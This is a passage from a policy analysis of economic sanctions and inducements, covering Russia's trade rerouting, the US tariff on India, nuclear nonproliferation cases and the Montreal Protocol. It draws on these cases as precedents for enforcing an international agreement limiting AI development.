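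Jiao and Wei's *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade* examines an earlier measure, the removal of Russian banks from SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. After the first removals in March 2022, EU exports to Russia fell by 24%, while Chinese exports fell by less than 5%. The results suggest that greater use of the yuan softened the effect on trade with non-Western countries, but that barter made no significant difference.

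Suppliers changed as well. Turkey's exports of sensitive goods to Russia fell in 2023 and 2024, while India's rose. The Atlantic Council attributes the increase partly to Russia's oil sales to India, which left Russia with more rupees than it could easily spend elsewhere. The United States had no control over these rupees, unlike Iran's oil money after 2013, and Russia apparently used some of them to buy the technology the coalition was trying to withhold.

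When one supplier stopped, another usually took over, and American officials followed the trade from country to country. According to CSIS, people and companies outside Russia made up just over 5% of those sanctioned under the main Russia order in 2022 and about a third in 2025.

### How much of the fall came from the order

China's exports to Russia fell only briefly. They were 16% lower in March 2024 than a year earlier, but only about 1% lower over the first half of the year. Total trade between the two countries grew from $240 billion in 2023 to $245 billion in 2024. China's monthly exports of high-priority goods to Russia fell more steeply, by roughly half between December 2023 and the following spring, although December had been exceptionally strong.

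Ribakova concludes that the order "likely contributed" to the drop in March, which seems right. The best evidence is that Chinese banks started refusing yuan payments for machine tools a few weeks after the order, with no obvious commercial reason, and that the goods they refused to handle were similar to those Washington had singled out. Chupilkin and colleagues also found less rerouting of products whose sellers usually rely on bank credit and guarantees, which shows that pressure on banks could work. Their data end in December 2023, however, so they don't test the effect of this order.

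The trade figures are weaker evidence. March 2023 was a very strong month for Chinese exports, so comparing against it exaggerates the drop. Russian companies had also finished much of their switch from European to Chinese suppliers by then, so growth would have slowed anyway.

The order explains even less of the decline in Turkey's exports of sensitive goods. They were already falling in 2023, before President Biden signed it, and Turkey had begun blocking the transit of sanctioned goods that March. CSIS finds that falls in trade through third countries only loosely match the timing of particular secondary sanctions. On this evidence, the order probably caused most of the payment trouble and part of the dip in the spring of 2024, but it did not keep total trade down for the year.

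Delays and higher prices still have some value to the sender, because a Russian arms factory that pays an intermediary and waits weeks for its parts makes fewer weapons with the same budget. But a sender that wants to deny the goods altogether gets much less from the same threat.

### Crude oil, gas and machines

The sanctions stopped much more trade in some goods than in others. Bhattathiripad and Veetil calculate that Russia's seaborne crude exports to coalition countries fell by about 91%, or about 2 million barrels a day, in the year after the EU's embargo of December 2022. Exports to Asia and Oceania rose by about 1.8 million barrels a day, so total volume hardly changed.

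| Trade that Russia lost | Size of the loss | Share replaced |
|---|---|---:|
| Seaborne crude sold to the coalition | About 2 million barrels a day | About 90% |
| Natural gas sold to the EU, 2021–23 | 122 billion cubic metres | 14%, by sales to China |
| Direct purchases of Western-brand industrial and dual-use goods, by 2023 | – | 40–60% |

The gas figures come from Ribakova, and those for Western-brand goods from Chupilkin and colleagues.

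Russia could redirect crude oil more easily than pipeline gas, because tankers can sail to other buyers, such as India, and many refineries can process the crude. Russia's gas exports to China more than doubled between 2021 and 2023, but they grew by only 17 billion cubic metres because there were no pipelines to carry more. Sanctions caused only part of the fall in Russia's gas sales to Europe, since Russia itself had cut supplies in 2022 to put pressure on Europe.

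The coalition wanted Russian crude to keep flowing because it feared a jump in world prices. It therefore combined the embargo with a price cap, which let Western companies ship or insure Russian oil for other countries only if it sold below a set price. The policy depended on India and China continuing to buy, so the unchanged volume was part of the plan, and the cap should be judged by its effect on Russia's income.

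The embargo and price cap did not do much to reduce Russia's oil revenue. Russia earned $189 billion from oil exports in 2024, compared with $181 billion in 2021. Its oil sold for about $10 a barrel less than Brent, the usual world benchmark, so the measures gave its remaining customers a discount. Russia also assembled a "shadow fleet" of tankers with no Western insurance or owners, which by mid-2024 carried more than 90% of its seaborne crude. Some of these ships turn off their tracking signals. *Watching Trade from Space* (Jung, 2025) used satellite radar to measure activity at Russian ports and found that much of the activity that disappeared from the tracking data at Baltic and Black Sea ports after February 2022 was still going on.

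Machines and chips were harder to replace than crude, but how much harder depends on what counts as a replacement. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) finds that Russia's imports of sanctioned products from the countries that sanctioned them fell by 55%. But *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) finds that other countries fully made up for the loss in a third of sanctioned products and in two thirds of "strategic" ones. These findings can both be true, because a Russian factory that can no longer buy a German machine tool may buy a Chinese one, and Russia's total imports of machine tools can then recover without any from Germany.

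Trade statistics can also show full replacement when Russia is getting fewer or worse goods. If prices rise by 25%, the same spending buys 20% less. A Chinese replacement machine may be less precise or wear out sooner. Bhattathiripad and Veetil assume that 50% to 80% of lost trade in machinery and specialised inputs goes unreplaced in the short run, compared with 5% to 10% for crude. They calculated only the crude figure from trade flows, and chose the machinery range as a plausible setting for their model.

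Most chips in Russian missiles are ordinary ones that many companies make, so losing one supplier is a nuisance. The most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them are much closer to a chokepoint. The Russian case is therefore a poor guide to how quickly China could replace an ASML machine. It is a fairly good guide to what would happen if the United States extended its controls to older equipment that other companies can supply.

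Secondary sanctions can work well when few companies can do a job, as two Russian gas projects show. In December 2019 Congress imposed sanctions on ships laying the Nord Stream 2 pipeline from Russia to Germany. The Swiss-based contractor Allseas withdrew almost immediately, and Russia finished the pipeline only after a long delay. In November 2023 the United States sanctioned Arctic LNG 2, a Russian terminal for liquefied gas. Major partners withdrew almost at once, and the terminal has exported only a small share of its capacity. Importing liquefied gas requires special ships and a receiving terminal, which are much harder to hide than a tanker of crude.

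### The tariff on India

In August 2025 the United States tried to change the Indian government's policy on buying Russian oil by penalizing India's whole economy. President Trump's extra 25% duty on Indian goods took effect on 27 August and brought the total American tariff on many of them to 50%. China bought more Russian oil than India did but faced no such duty, probably because it could retaliate by withholding rare earths.

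Indian refiners saved money by buying Russian oil, but the duty fell on Indian makers of clothes, jewellery and frozen shrimp, who lost American orders. A threat to cut refiners off from their banks would have given them a direct reason to stop buying. For the duty to work, the Indian government had to decide that its exporters mattered more than cheap oil and then persuade the refiners to give it up.

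India could lose more in exports to the United States than it saved on Russian oil. At 1.7 million barrels a day and a discount of $10 a barrel, it would save about $6 billion a year, before paying for longer voyages. It had sold the United States about $87 billion of goods in 2024. But giving way in public would have invited further demands, and Indian officials pointed out that Washington had earlier encouraged them to buy the oil.

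India bought roughly 1.6 to 1.7 million barrels of Russian crude a day from August to October 2025, according to tanker-tracking estimates. Its purchases rose to about 1.8 million barrels a day in November, then fell to about 1.2 million in December and stayed near that level in January. Hilgenstock, writing before the drop, thought that India had so far refused to cut its purchases and that the tariff might have been too low.

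US sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, explain the timing better than the tariff does. The United States announced them on 22 October. They took effect on 21 November and also threatened the companies' customers around the world, according to FREE Policy Briefs' *U.S. Sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil*. Indian refiners appear to have bought heavily before the deadline and cut back after it. The threat to individual companies coincided with a drop of about a third in Indian purchases within weeks, after the tariff had been in force for nearly three months with no visible effect.

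The tariff may still have helped, because it gave India's government a reason not to protect its refiners from the new sanctions. The EU had also announced a ban, starting in January 2026, on fuel made from Russian crude, which threatened refiners that sold to Europe. Monthly totals cannot show how much each of these contributed.

In early February 2026 the United States and India announced a trade deal, and President Trump removed the extra duty with effect from 7 February. The White House said that India had committed to stop importing Russian oil, while India's government spoke only of buying from a wider range of suppliers. The relief was conditional, because the order removing the duty required American officials to monitor whether India resumed its purchases. The war with Iran began three weeks later and disrupted oil supplies from the Gulf, so India's later purchases are a poor test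 of whether it meant to honour the deal.

On 20 February the US Supreme Court ruled, by six votes to three, that the emergency powers law behind this duty and many others does not authorise tariffs. Lower courts had already ruled against similar tariffs in 2025, so India had some reason to think the duty might not last. In the earlier notation, the litigation lowered *p* while the tariff was still in force.

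A president can still impose tariffs under other laws, but these fit the purpose badly. One allows tariffs of up to 15% for 150 days to deal with a balance-of-payments problem, and another requires an investigation into unfair trade practices first. The ruling did not affect the Treasury's power over foreign banks, because the emergency law expressly allows the president to block financial transactions. But it weakened the secondary tariffs that *America's AI Action Plan* had recommended against countries that backfill. A president who wanted to impose them quickly on a supplier of chipmaking equipment would probably need Congress to pass a new law.

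## Nuclear weapons: how states were pressed or paid to give them up

Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for an agreement that limits AI development, because they aimed to get each state to forgo a powerful technology of its own. The campaigns against Iranian oil and Russian trade mainly aimed to stop third countries from dealing with Iran or Russia. In the nuclear cases, the target is also the state being restricted, and *c*, the cost of joining, includes whatever safety or status that state expected from the bomb.

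These efforts have gone better than many people predicted in the 1960s. Nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did over the next three decades, according to Brown University's profile of Nicholas Miller, a political scientist who studies why the number fell. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

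The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. The text published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, sets different duties for two groups of members. The five that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise not to help anyone else get one, and to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and accept IAEA inspections, called safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, they keep the right to nuclear energy, and members that can provide equipment and knowledge promise to help them.

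The civilian help is the inducement, *I*. The treaty also raises *a*, a state's own benefit from joining, because a country needs a bomb less if its neighbours have given theirs up.

At first the inducement was weak, because a state could get much of what was offered without joining. The treaty let members sell nuclear equipment to outsiders as long as the IAEA inspected what they sold. An outsider could therefore buy one reactor under inspection and build another that nobody inspected. The United States closed this gap for its own exports in 1978 by requiring safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, did the same in 1992.

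Countries with nuclear reactors often depended on foreign fuel, so a supplier could threaten to cut it off. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, counted 31 countries with working nuclear energy programmes but only 12 that made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. American officials saw as early as 1957 that they could use this threat, and the Soviet Union controlled its own clients' programmes in much the same way.

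Miller lists 28 countries that built, began building or inherited power reactors but never pursued nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2009. Only Argentina had a power reactor running before it started a weapons programme, and scholars dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb. Miller also cites research that found countries with more civilian nuclear agreements are more likely to seek weapons. Both findings can be true if foreign help makes a bomb easier to build but also gives suppliers more power to object.

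The treaty sets no penalty for cheating, and a member can leave on three months' notice. Iraq was a member when it began secretly enriching uranium in the 1980s, and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War of 1991 exposed the programme. Enforcement therefore fell to powerful states, above all the United States.

The Soviet Union, like the United States, mostly wanted to keep other states from having nuclear weapons. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of Miller's 2018 book *Stopping the Bomb*, Andrew Coe argues that if either superpower had let its friends build nuclear weapons, the other would have done the same, leaving both worse off. A country under American pressure therefore could not expect Moscow to supply a bomb. American officials have no similar help from Beijing in restricting chips.

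### Six countries under pressure

The table compares six countries that the United States tried to stop or disarm.

| Country | Demand | Main tool | Dependence on the sender | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1975–76 | Cancel a plutonium plant | Threats to protection and reactor supply | Very high | Cancelled it |
| Taiwan, 1976–88 | Stop plutonium work | Threats to security ties and reactor fuel | Very high | Stopped, resumed in secret, stopped again |
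| Pakistan, 1977–98 | Stop making weapons | Aid cuts, often waived | High for arms and aid, but mutual | Tested weapons in 1998 |
| Ukraine, 1994 | Hand over inherited warheads | Money, reactor fuel, assurances | High | Handed over all of them by 1996 |
| North Korea, 1994 | Freeze plutonium production | Reactors, fuel oil | Very low | Froze it for eight years, tested in 2006 |
| Libya, 2003 | Dismantle its programme | Relief from sanctions | Little trade, but needed oil investment | Dismantled it |

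**South Korea** began its nuclear weapons programme after the United States decided in 1970 to withdraw one of its two army divisions there. President Park Chung-hee arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger financing for South Korea's next power reactor and, eventually, the whole security relationship. Canada, which was also selling the country a reactor, applied similar pressure. South Korea cancelled the plant in January 1976.

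Losing American protection would have been a severe penalty for South Korea, which relied on American troops to deter the North Korean army just across its border. A bomb would have taken years to build, and the country might have had to spend them without that protection.

**Taiwan** depended on the United States just as heavily, for weapons and for fuel for its reactors. In 1976 it promised to stop reprocessing, and the following year Washington made it dismantle the equipment. But scientists resumed some of the work in secret. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at the nuclear institute, fled to the United States after years as a CIA informant. Washington then had Taiwan shut down the research reactor that could have supplied the plutonium.

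Neither the NPT, to which Taiwan had been a party since 1970, nor an explicit promise to Washington had secured lasting compliance. The American threat was enough to stop the programme whenever Washington knew about it, but Washington needed a well-placed informer to detect the second attempt.

**Pakistan** started its programme in 1972, after losing a war to India. The United States helped persuade France to abandon the sale of a reprocessing plant, but Pakistan was already developing enrichment with designs and supplier lists that the engineer A. Q. Khan had brought from the Netherlands. President Carter cut off aid in 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan to channel weapons to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 the Reagan administration agreed a package of $3.2 billion in economic and military aid, and Congress let it waive the nuclear sanctions.

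From 1985, American law allowed most of this aid only if the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and Bush did so until 1990. By then Soviet troops had left Afghanistan and Pakistan's help mattered less, but Pakistan already had most of what it needed to build a weapon. It tested weapons in May 1998, weeks after India did.

The tests triggered sanctions on both countries, but Congress soon let the president waive them. The Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000) describes a 1998 law that allowed waivers for one year, except on military matters, and a 1999 law that made the authority indefinite and covered all three main nuclear sanctions laws. President George W. Bush waived the remaining nuclear sanctions after the attacks of September 2001, when the United States again needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

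Pakistan depended on American aid, but for most of the 1980s it had good reason to expect the aid anyway. This made *p* very low and, as Coe points out, also made the aid ineffective as an inducement. Miller thinks a better offer, such as a stronger formal alliance, might have worked.

**Ukraine** inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, more than Britain, France and China had together. In January 1994 it agreed with Russia and the United States to send them to Russia. In exchange, Russia would return fuel for Ukraine's power reactors, Ukraine would get relief from some of its energy debts, and the United States would pay for much of the dismantling and increase its economic aid. The last warheads had left by June 1996.

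In December 1994, when Ukraine joined the NPT, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum. They promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to defend Ukraine as they would a NATO ally.

Ukraine could not readily use its arsenal, which helps explain why the price looks low for so many weapons. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and the warheads would have needed maintenance that Ukraine could not yet provide. Ukraine's economy was also collapsing, and it relied on Russia for gas and reactor fuel. It was giving up the chance to turn the weapons into a usable force, which would have been very expensive and which every major power opposed.

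**North Korea** traded almost nothing with the United States, so Washington had little to withdraw. In October 1994, after a crisis that nearly led to war, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium reactor and reprocessing plant under inspection. In return, an American-led consortium would build two power reactors less suited to making weapons and supply 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first was ready. The United States also promised to ease sanctions and move towards normal relations.

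The agreement froze plutonium production for eight years. But Congress was hostile to it, oil often arrived late, and builders poured the first concrete for the reactors only in August 2002, although one of them was due to be finished in 2003. Meanwhile, North Korea started a secret enrichment programme. The deal collapsed after American officials confronted North Korea about the programme in October 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced that it was leaving the NPT, and tested a weapon in 2006.

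CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary by Miller, says that North Korea violated the spirit of the deal, but only after the United States had repeatedly delayed the benefits. Prompt delivery might not have saved the deal, because North Korea may have wanted a second route to the bomb anyway, but the delays left it with less to lose by cheating.

**Libya** announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It had bought enrichment equipment and a bomb design from Khan's network but was still far from making a weapon. The UN had lifted its sanctions three months earlier, after Libya accepted responsibility for the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie. American sanctions still limited investment in Libyan oil. The United States lifted most of them in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

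Sanctions had been in place for years before Libya gave up its nuclear programme, so they alone cannot explain the timing. The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 and the seizure that October of a ship carrying centrifuge parts probably mattered too. Jacob (2023), whose study covers Libya, Taiwan, Iraq and Iran, finds that sanctions have at times played a significant intermediary role in ending programmes, by limiting resources or changing a government's motives. In Libya's case, a change in motives seems more likely, because the government still had money to buy centrifuges but wanted foreign companies back in its oil fields.

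### Miller's study of countries that never started

Sanctions seem rather ineffective if we count only existing weapons programmes, because that leaves out governments that considered a programme and decided not to risk it. In *Stopping the Bomb*, Miller found that American sanctions ended an existing programme in only three of 22 cases.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, looked for those missing successes. The study examined whether a country's economic and security dependence on the United States affected its chance of starting a nuclear weapons programme. It used a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions over nuclear weapons, and detailed histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes.

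The study treats the late 1970s as a turning point. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Congress passed laws that required the government to cut aid to countries acquiring sensitive nuclear technology. Before these laws, a country might reasonably have doubted that the United States would punish an ally. Afterwards the threat was more credible, at least for countries that the United States did not urgently need.

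Miller found that dependent countries became less likely to start programmes after the change, while independent ones carried on much as before, as we would expect if the threat worked. Since the late 1970s, only isolated, inward-looking governments have pursued nuclear weapons, and these are the governments that sanctions hurt least.

Counting only imposed sanctions can hide the effect of the threat. Suppose twenty governments want a bomb. The threat of sanctions persuades sixteen not to start, and imposed sanctions stop one of the four that start anyway. Imposed sanctions then have a success rate of 25%, but the policy as a whole has stopped seventeen of the twenty governments, or 85%. A threat that deters more governments leaves more stubborn ones to sanction, so a very effective threat can produce a poor record for imposed sanctions.

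Sanctions can still stop an existing programme if its government misjudged the risk when it started. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before the laws of the 1970s and had reason to expect a milder response. Iraq expected American sanctions but faced much broader ones. Pakistan expected to avoid sanctions in the 1980s and was largely right.

### Objections to the study

Julia Macdonald, in Saunders and colleagues, notes that the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group at about the same time as the 1970s laws. Dependent countries may have stopped trying because they could no longer buy the equipment. Miller replies that export controls should have affected everyone, since the Soviet Union and the main European suppliers were also members. Yet the countries that no longer started programmes were those close to the United States.

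Matthew Fuhrmann raises a similar doubt about the NPT, which took effect only a few years before the laws. Miller's statistical results hold after accounting for whether a country had ratified the treaty, and ratification also seems to reduce the chance of a programme. Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, so the treaty was not enough by itself. But Fuhrmann argues that it may have changed expectations even among countries outside it, and the treaty and the laws came too close together to separate their effects with confidence.

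Jayita Sarkar doubts that American policy was consistent enough to have the effect Miller describes. Washington made exceptions for Pakistan and India, and in the 1970s it struggled to stop France and West Germany from selling sensitive technology. Miller answers that the European sales eventually stopped. Before 1980, America's European allies had exported enrichment or reprocessing technology to seven countries, including Pakistan, Iraq and Brazil. Since then, there has been no clear case of a European government backing such a transfer. Ending the sales took years of pressure on friendly suppliers, much like the dispute over ASML's machines.

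There is also little direct evidence of what the deterred governments were thinking. Miller mostly infers their thinking from their behaviour, as Macdonald observes and Miller accepts. A government that never wanted a bomb looks the same in the data as one that wanted one but feared sanctions.

The most difficult problem is that the United States has often promised to defend the countries that depend on it. South Korea, for example, may need a bomb less because American troops would fight for it. New Paradigms Forum's *U.S. Strength and Alliance Relationships* credits these alliances and American military strength with preventing much of the spread of nuclear weapons that the CIA feared in the 1960s. If that is right, American protection explains some of the restraint that seems to come from fear of sanctions.

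The timing partly supports Miller. South Korea already had an American defence treaty when it started its programme, so protection had not been enough to prevent one. But South Korea started the programme because it thought that protection was weakening, and stopped when Washington threatened to weaken it further. The alliance was an inducement and the threat to end it was a penalty, as with American aid to CoCom's members.

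Carrying out such a threat is dangerous because an ally that loses American protection has a stronger reason to build a bomb. Truman similarly thought that ending aid would push Western Europe to trade more with the East. The threat also works only on countries that want protection. Miller partly credits inducements for the 2015 agreement with Iran, and does not claim that threats are always better.

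### Promises made to a state that has disarmed

Russia broke the promises it had made in Budapest when it annexed Crimea in 2014 and again when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States and Britain sent weapons and money but did not fight, which the memorandum had not required them to do. A rebellion broke out in Libya in 2011. The UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and a NATO air campaign helped the rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, whom they killed that October. North Korea's foreign ministry had already described the 2003 deal as a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it.

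Neither case proves that keeping the weapons would have prevented the war. Ukraine might never have gained control of its warheads, and Russia might have attacked in the 1990s to stop it from trying. Libya might not have had a bomb by 2011. Its deal included no public promise that NATO would stay out of a civil war, though CNAS says Gaddafi had received informal security assurances. North Korea had tested two weapons before Gaddafi fell, so his fate cannot explain why it built them, though it may help to explain why it has kept them.

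Other governments can become more cautious without proof, because they can see that the disarmed state bore nearly all the risk if the promise failed. Ukraine received fuel, money and debt relief within a few years of the deal, and the governments that promised them had a reasonably good record of delivering. But the security promise had to hold indefinitely, and Ukraine gave up its warheads before it could find out whether the promise would hold.

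Paying in instalments can limit a state's loss if the sender stops paying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state values its programme at 20 and the sender offers 30, in five yearly payments of 6. If the state dismantles everything in the first year and the sender stops after one payment, the state is 14 worse off. If it instead dismantles a fifth of the programme each year, worth 4, and continues only after receiving that year's 6, it can never be more than 4 worse off. Ukraine partly followed this pattern, sending its warheads away in batches while receiving reactor fuel in return. Instalments are less useful for security promises, because nobody can deliver twenty years of protection from invasion in advance.

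Broken promises also weaken threats. CNAS argues that sanctions deter only if a government believes it can avoid them by giving up its programme. Iraq remained under sanctions after it dismantled its weapons programmes in the 1990s, and the United States then invaded, largely because it mistakenly believed the programmes still existed. The renewed sanctions on Iran in 2018 gave other governments another reason to doubt that giving up a programme would spare them from sanctions.

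The condition for joining assumed that a state that joins escapes the penalty. If the state expects the penalty with probability *p′* even after joining, the threat adds only (*p* − *p′*)*S* to its reasons to join. With *S* = 10 and *p* = 0.9, the threat adds 9 if joining removes all risk of punishment, but only 3 if the state still sees a 60% chance of it. Harsher sanctions do little to solve this problem, and reducing *p′* would be more useful.

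CNAS suggests ways to make promises of sanctions relief more credible. Congress could get a chance to vote down a nuclear deal at the outset, so that members who let it pass would be less willing to undermine it later. Government export credits could bring the benefits of sanctions relief sooner, since companies are often slow to return. Washington could also settle the nuclear dispute first, without making relief depend on other disputes. These steps would help with economic promises but would do much less to reassure a government that fears invasion or overthrow.

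The trust an AI agreement would require depends on what members had to give up. A state that paused its most advanced research but kept its chips, factories and engineers could resume if others broke their promises, though it might have fallen behind. A state that destroyed its chips and could not make or buy new ones would be much closer to Ukraine's position. The first arrangement is easier to accept, but it lets any member leave quickly, so members would have to watch each other more closely.

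## The Montreal Protocol: trade bans for outsiders and money for poorer members

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits its members to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and foam, and for cleaning electronics. Like the NPT, the Protocol requires each member to give up something useful. A state that refused to join would still benefit from the ozone layer that others protected, so every government had a reason to leave the work to others. Yet every UN member had joined by 2009, whereas India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the NPT.

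The original treaty required rich members to halve their production and consumption of CFCs. In 1992 they agreed to stop almost entirely by the end of 1995. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person each year got ten extra years to comply, but few of them found this attractive enough to join. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, notes that by 1989 Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only large CFC users in the developing world that had joined. Forecasters expected India and China alone to account for a third of the world's CFC consumption by 2008.

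Members used two measures to bring these countries into the treaty. Article 4 restricted trade with outsiders, and from 1990 a fund paid poorer members' extra costs of complying.

### The trade ban

Article 4, which some draft AI treaties copy, covered three kinds of goods. The dates come from the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997).

| Goods traded with non-members | Rule |
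|---|---|
| CFCs and halons (used in fire extinguishers) | Import ban from 1990, export ban from 1993 |
| Products containing them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners | Import ban by 1993 |
| Products made with them but not containing them, such as electronics | Members considered a ban and dropped the idea in 1993 |

A country could avoid the trade ban without joining the treaty if it showed that it was meeting the treaty's limits. The penalty depended on what a state did with the chemicals, so a state that changed its behaviour could be fairly sure of avoiding it.

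The treaty also gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers' countries to join. It defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. Any CFCs a chemical company sold to a non-member therefore counted toward its own country's consumption limit.

South Korea had much to lose from Article 4. By 1990 it was making about half of the CFCs it used, and it could probably have made the rest. But its electronics exports were worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and electronics makers commonly cleaned their products with CFCs, so a ban on goods made with CFCs would have threatened its sales to the United States and Europe. South Korea joined in 1992, although it expected giving up CFCs to cost far more than the fund would pay. The threat of that ban was probably one of several reasons it joined. In 1993 the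 members dropped the ban before it took effect, because experts had advised that detecting traces of CFCs in finished goods would cost more than it was worth.

### What India and China asked for

India and China could make their own CFCs and had huge domestic markets, so they had less to fear from the trade ban. DeSombre adds that countries able to produce the chemicals might have formed a trading bloc outside the treaty and supplied the other countries that stayed out. Both governments made clear they would join only if they received adequate funding.

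China had proposed an international fund in 1989. India pressed especially hard for technology, because it wanted its own companies to make the substitutes instead of buying them from Western companies. Developing countries asked for this technology on "preferential and non-commercial terms". In London in June 1990, the rich members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, but on technology they promised only "fair and most favourable conditions". They also accepted a clause acknowledging that poorer members' ability to meet their obligations would depend on this help.

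The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of doing without the chemicals. If a hypothetical refrigerator factory would cost $10 million with CFCs and $12 million without them, the fund could pay the $2 million difference. Its first budget was $160 million for 1991–93, and the members set aside another $80 million for India and China. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and most other developing countries followed.

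Seven donor countries and seven recipients run the fund, and a vote needs a majority of each group. Recipients can therefore block decisions they think unfair, which gives them more reason to trust the promise of payment (*q*, in the earlier notation) than Ukraine or North Korea had. Donors had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007 (Barrett 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*).

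The prospect of payment also weakened the incentive to cut back early and, much as Baldwin warned, rewarded the behaviour it was meant to end. Between 1986 and 1994, China's consumption of CFCs and halons nearly doubled and India's nearly tripled, as the treaty allowed. DeSombre points out that these countries gained little by holding back, since they could use the cheap chemicals and expect the fund to pay for replacing them later. In 1995 the fund's committee ruled out paying to convert or close plants built after that August. The following year China applied for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others, and the committee eventually disallowed such funding. Countries seeking money to convert or close a plant had to show that their total consumption was falling.

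### Barrett's tipping point

The economist Scott Barrett argues that the trade ban made staying out more expensive as more countries joined, whereas without it a state would have saved money by staying out however many others joined. Gorecki (2019), describing Barrett's work, calls the result a coordination agreement, in which each country's best choice depends heavily on what it expects others to do.

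Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state loses 6 by joining, after allowing for its own benefit from a healthier ozone layer. If it stays out, it loses trade worth 1 with each member. With 5 members, it loses less by staying out, so it doesn't join. With 6 members, the losses are equal. With 7, it loses more by staying out, so it joins. The next state then faces 8 members and has a stronger reason to join, and the process continues until every state is in. But if no state has joined, a state loses no trade by staying out, so none wants to go first.

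A minimum number of ratifications solves this. Suppose the treaty takes effect only when eight states have ratified it. A government can ratify early without risk, because the treaty doesn't bind it until seven others have ratified too. Once all eight have joined, any member that left would lose the other seven as trading partners, so none wants to leave. The Protocol required eleven ratifications, from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986.

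The example leaves out one cost, because a state that joins must also stop trading with those still outside. Lecture slides from Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2021) set out a version of Barrett's model that includes this. If there are 20 other states and *k* of them are members, joining costs 6 + (20 − *k*) and staying out costs *k*. The state joins only when

**k > 6 + (20 − k), or k > 13**

The tipping point has risen from 6 to 13. If a fund pays 4 of the 6, the tipping point falls to 11. This helps to explain why India and China were worth paying for. Their membership made the treaty's members a more valuable market and deprived countries that stayed outside of their most useful trading partners. The OECD similarly concludes that the fund was critical in bringing in India and China, and that the trade restrictions then made joining the best choice for practically every other country.

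The tipping argument has some statistical support. Research by Ulrich Wagner, cited in Barrett and Dannenberg's *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019), found that early adoption of the treaty by some countries led others to adopt it.

Members must also be able to carry out the ban without hurting themselves too much. Barrett observes that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe, and the United States did hesitate to punish large Chinese banks over Iran's oil. The Protocol's members, by contrast, were already giving up CFCs and lost little by refusing to import them. The ban also benefited them by stopping producers from moving to a non-member country and exporting the same goods back.

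The import ban took effect in 1990, before China and India had joined, so Barrett's claim that members never had to impose it is a little too strong. But by 1997 only 24 countries remained outside the protocol. They had about 120 million people between them, and none was a significant producer or consumer of the chemicals.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Climate change is a harder case because almost every industry emits carbon dioxide. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would adopt a common minimum carbon price and put a tariff on imports from non-members. The tariff would apply at the same rate to all goods, regardless of how much carbon was emitted in making them. This makes it both a stronger penalty and easier to administer than a tax on each product's emissions.

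Nordhaus tested the idea in a computer model that divided the world into 15 regions. He tried carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton, and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no club survived. At the two lower carbon prices, a tariff of a few per cent brought in all or nearly all of the regions. A price of $50 required a higher tariff, and at $100 some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff. In the earlier notation, a higher carbon price raises *c*, the cost of joining, so the penalty *S* has to rise with it.

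The model assumes that every country agrees beforehand not to retaliate against the club. Barrett and Dannenberg consider that promise unbelievable, because fear of retaliation keeps countries from raising tariffs. In their own simple model, which allows retaliation, a tariff is more likely to achieve nothing. Even where a tariff can work, countries may still settle on an outcome in which nobody joins the club. The CFC ban was less exposed to retaliation because it covered a few products that members were abandoning anyway.

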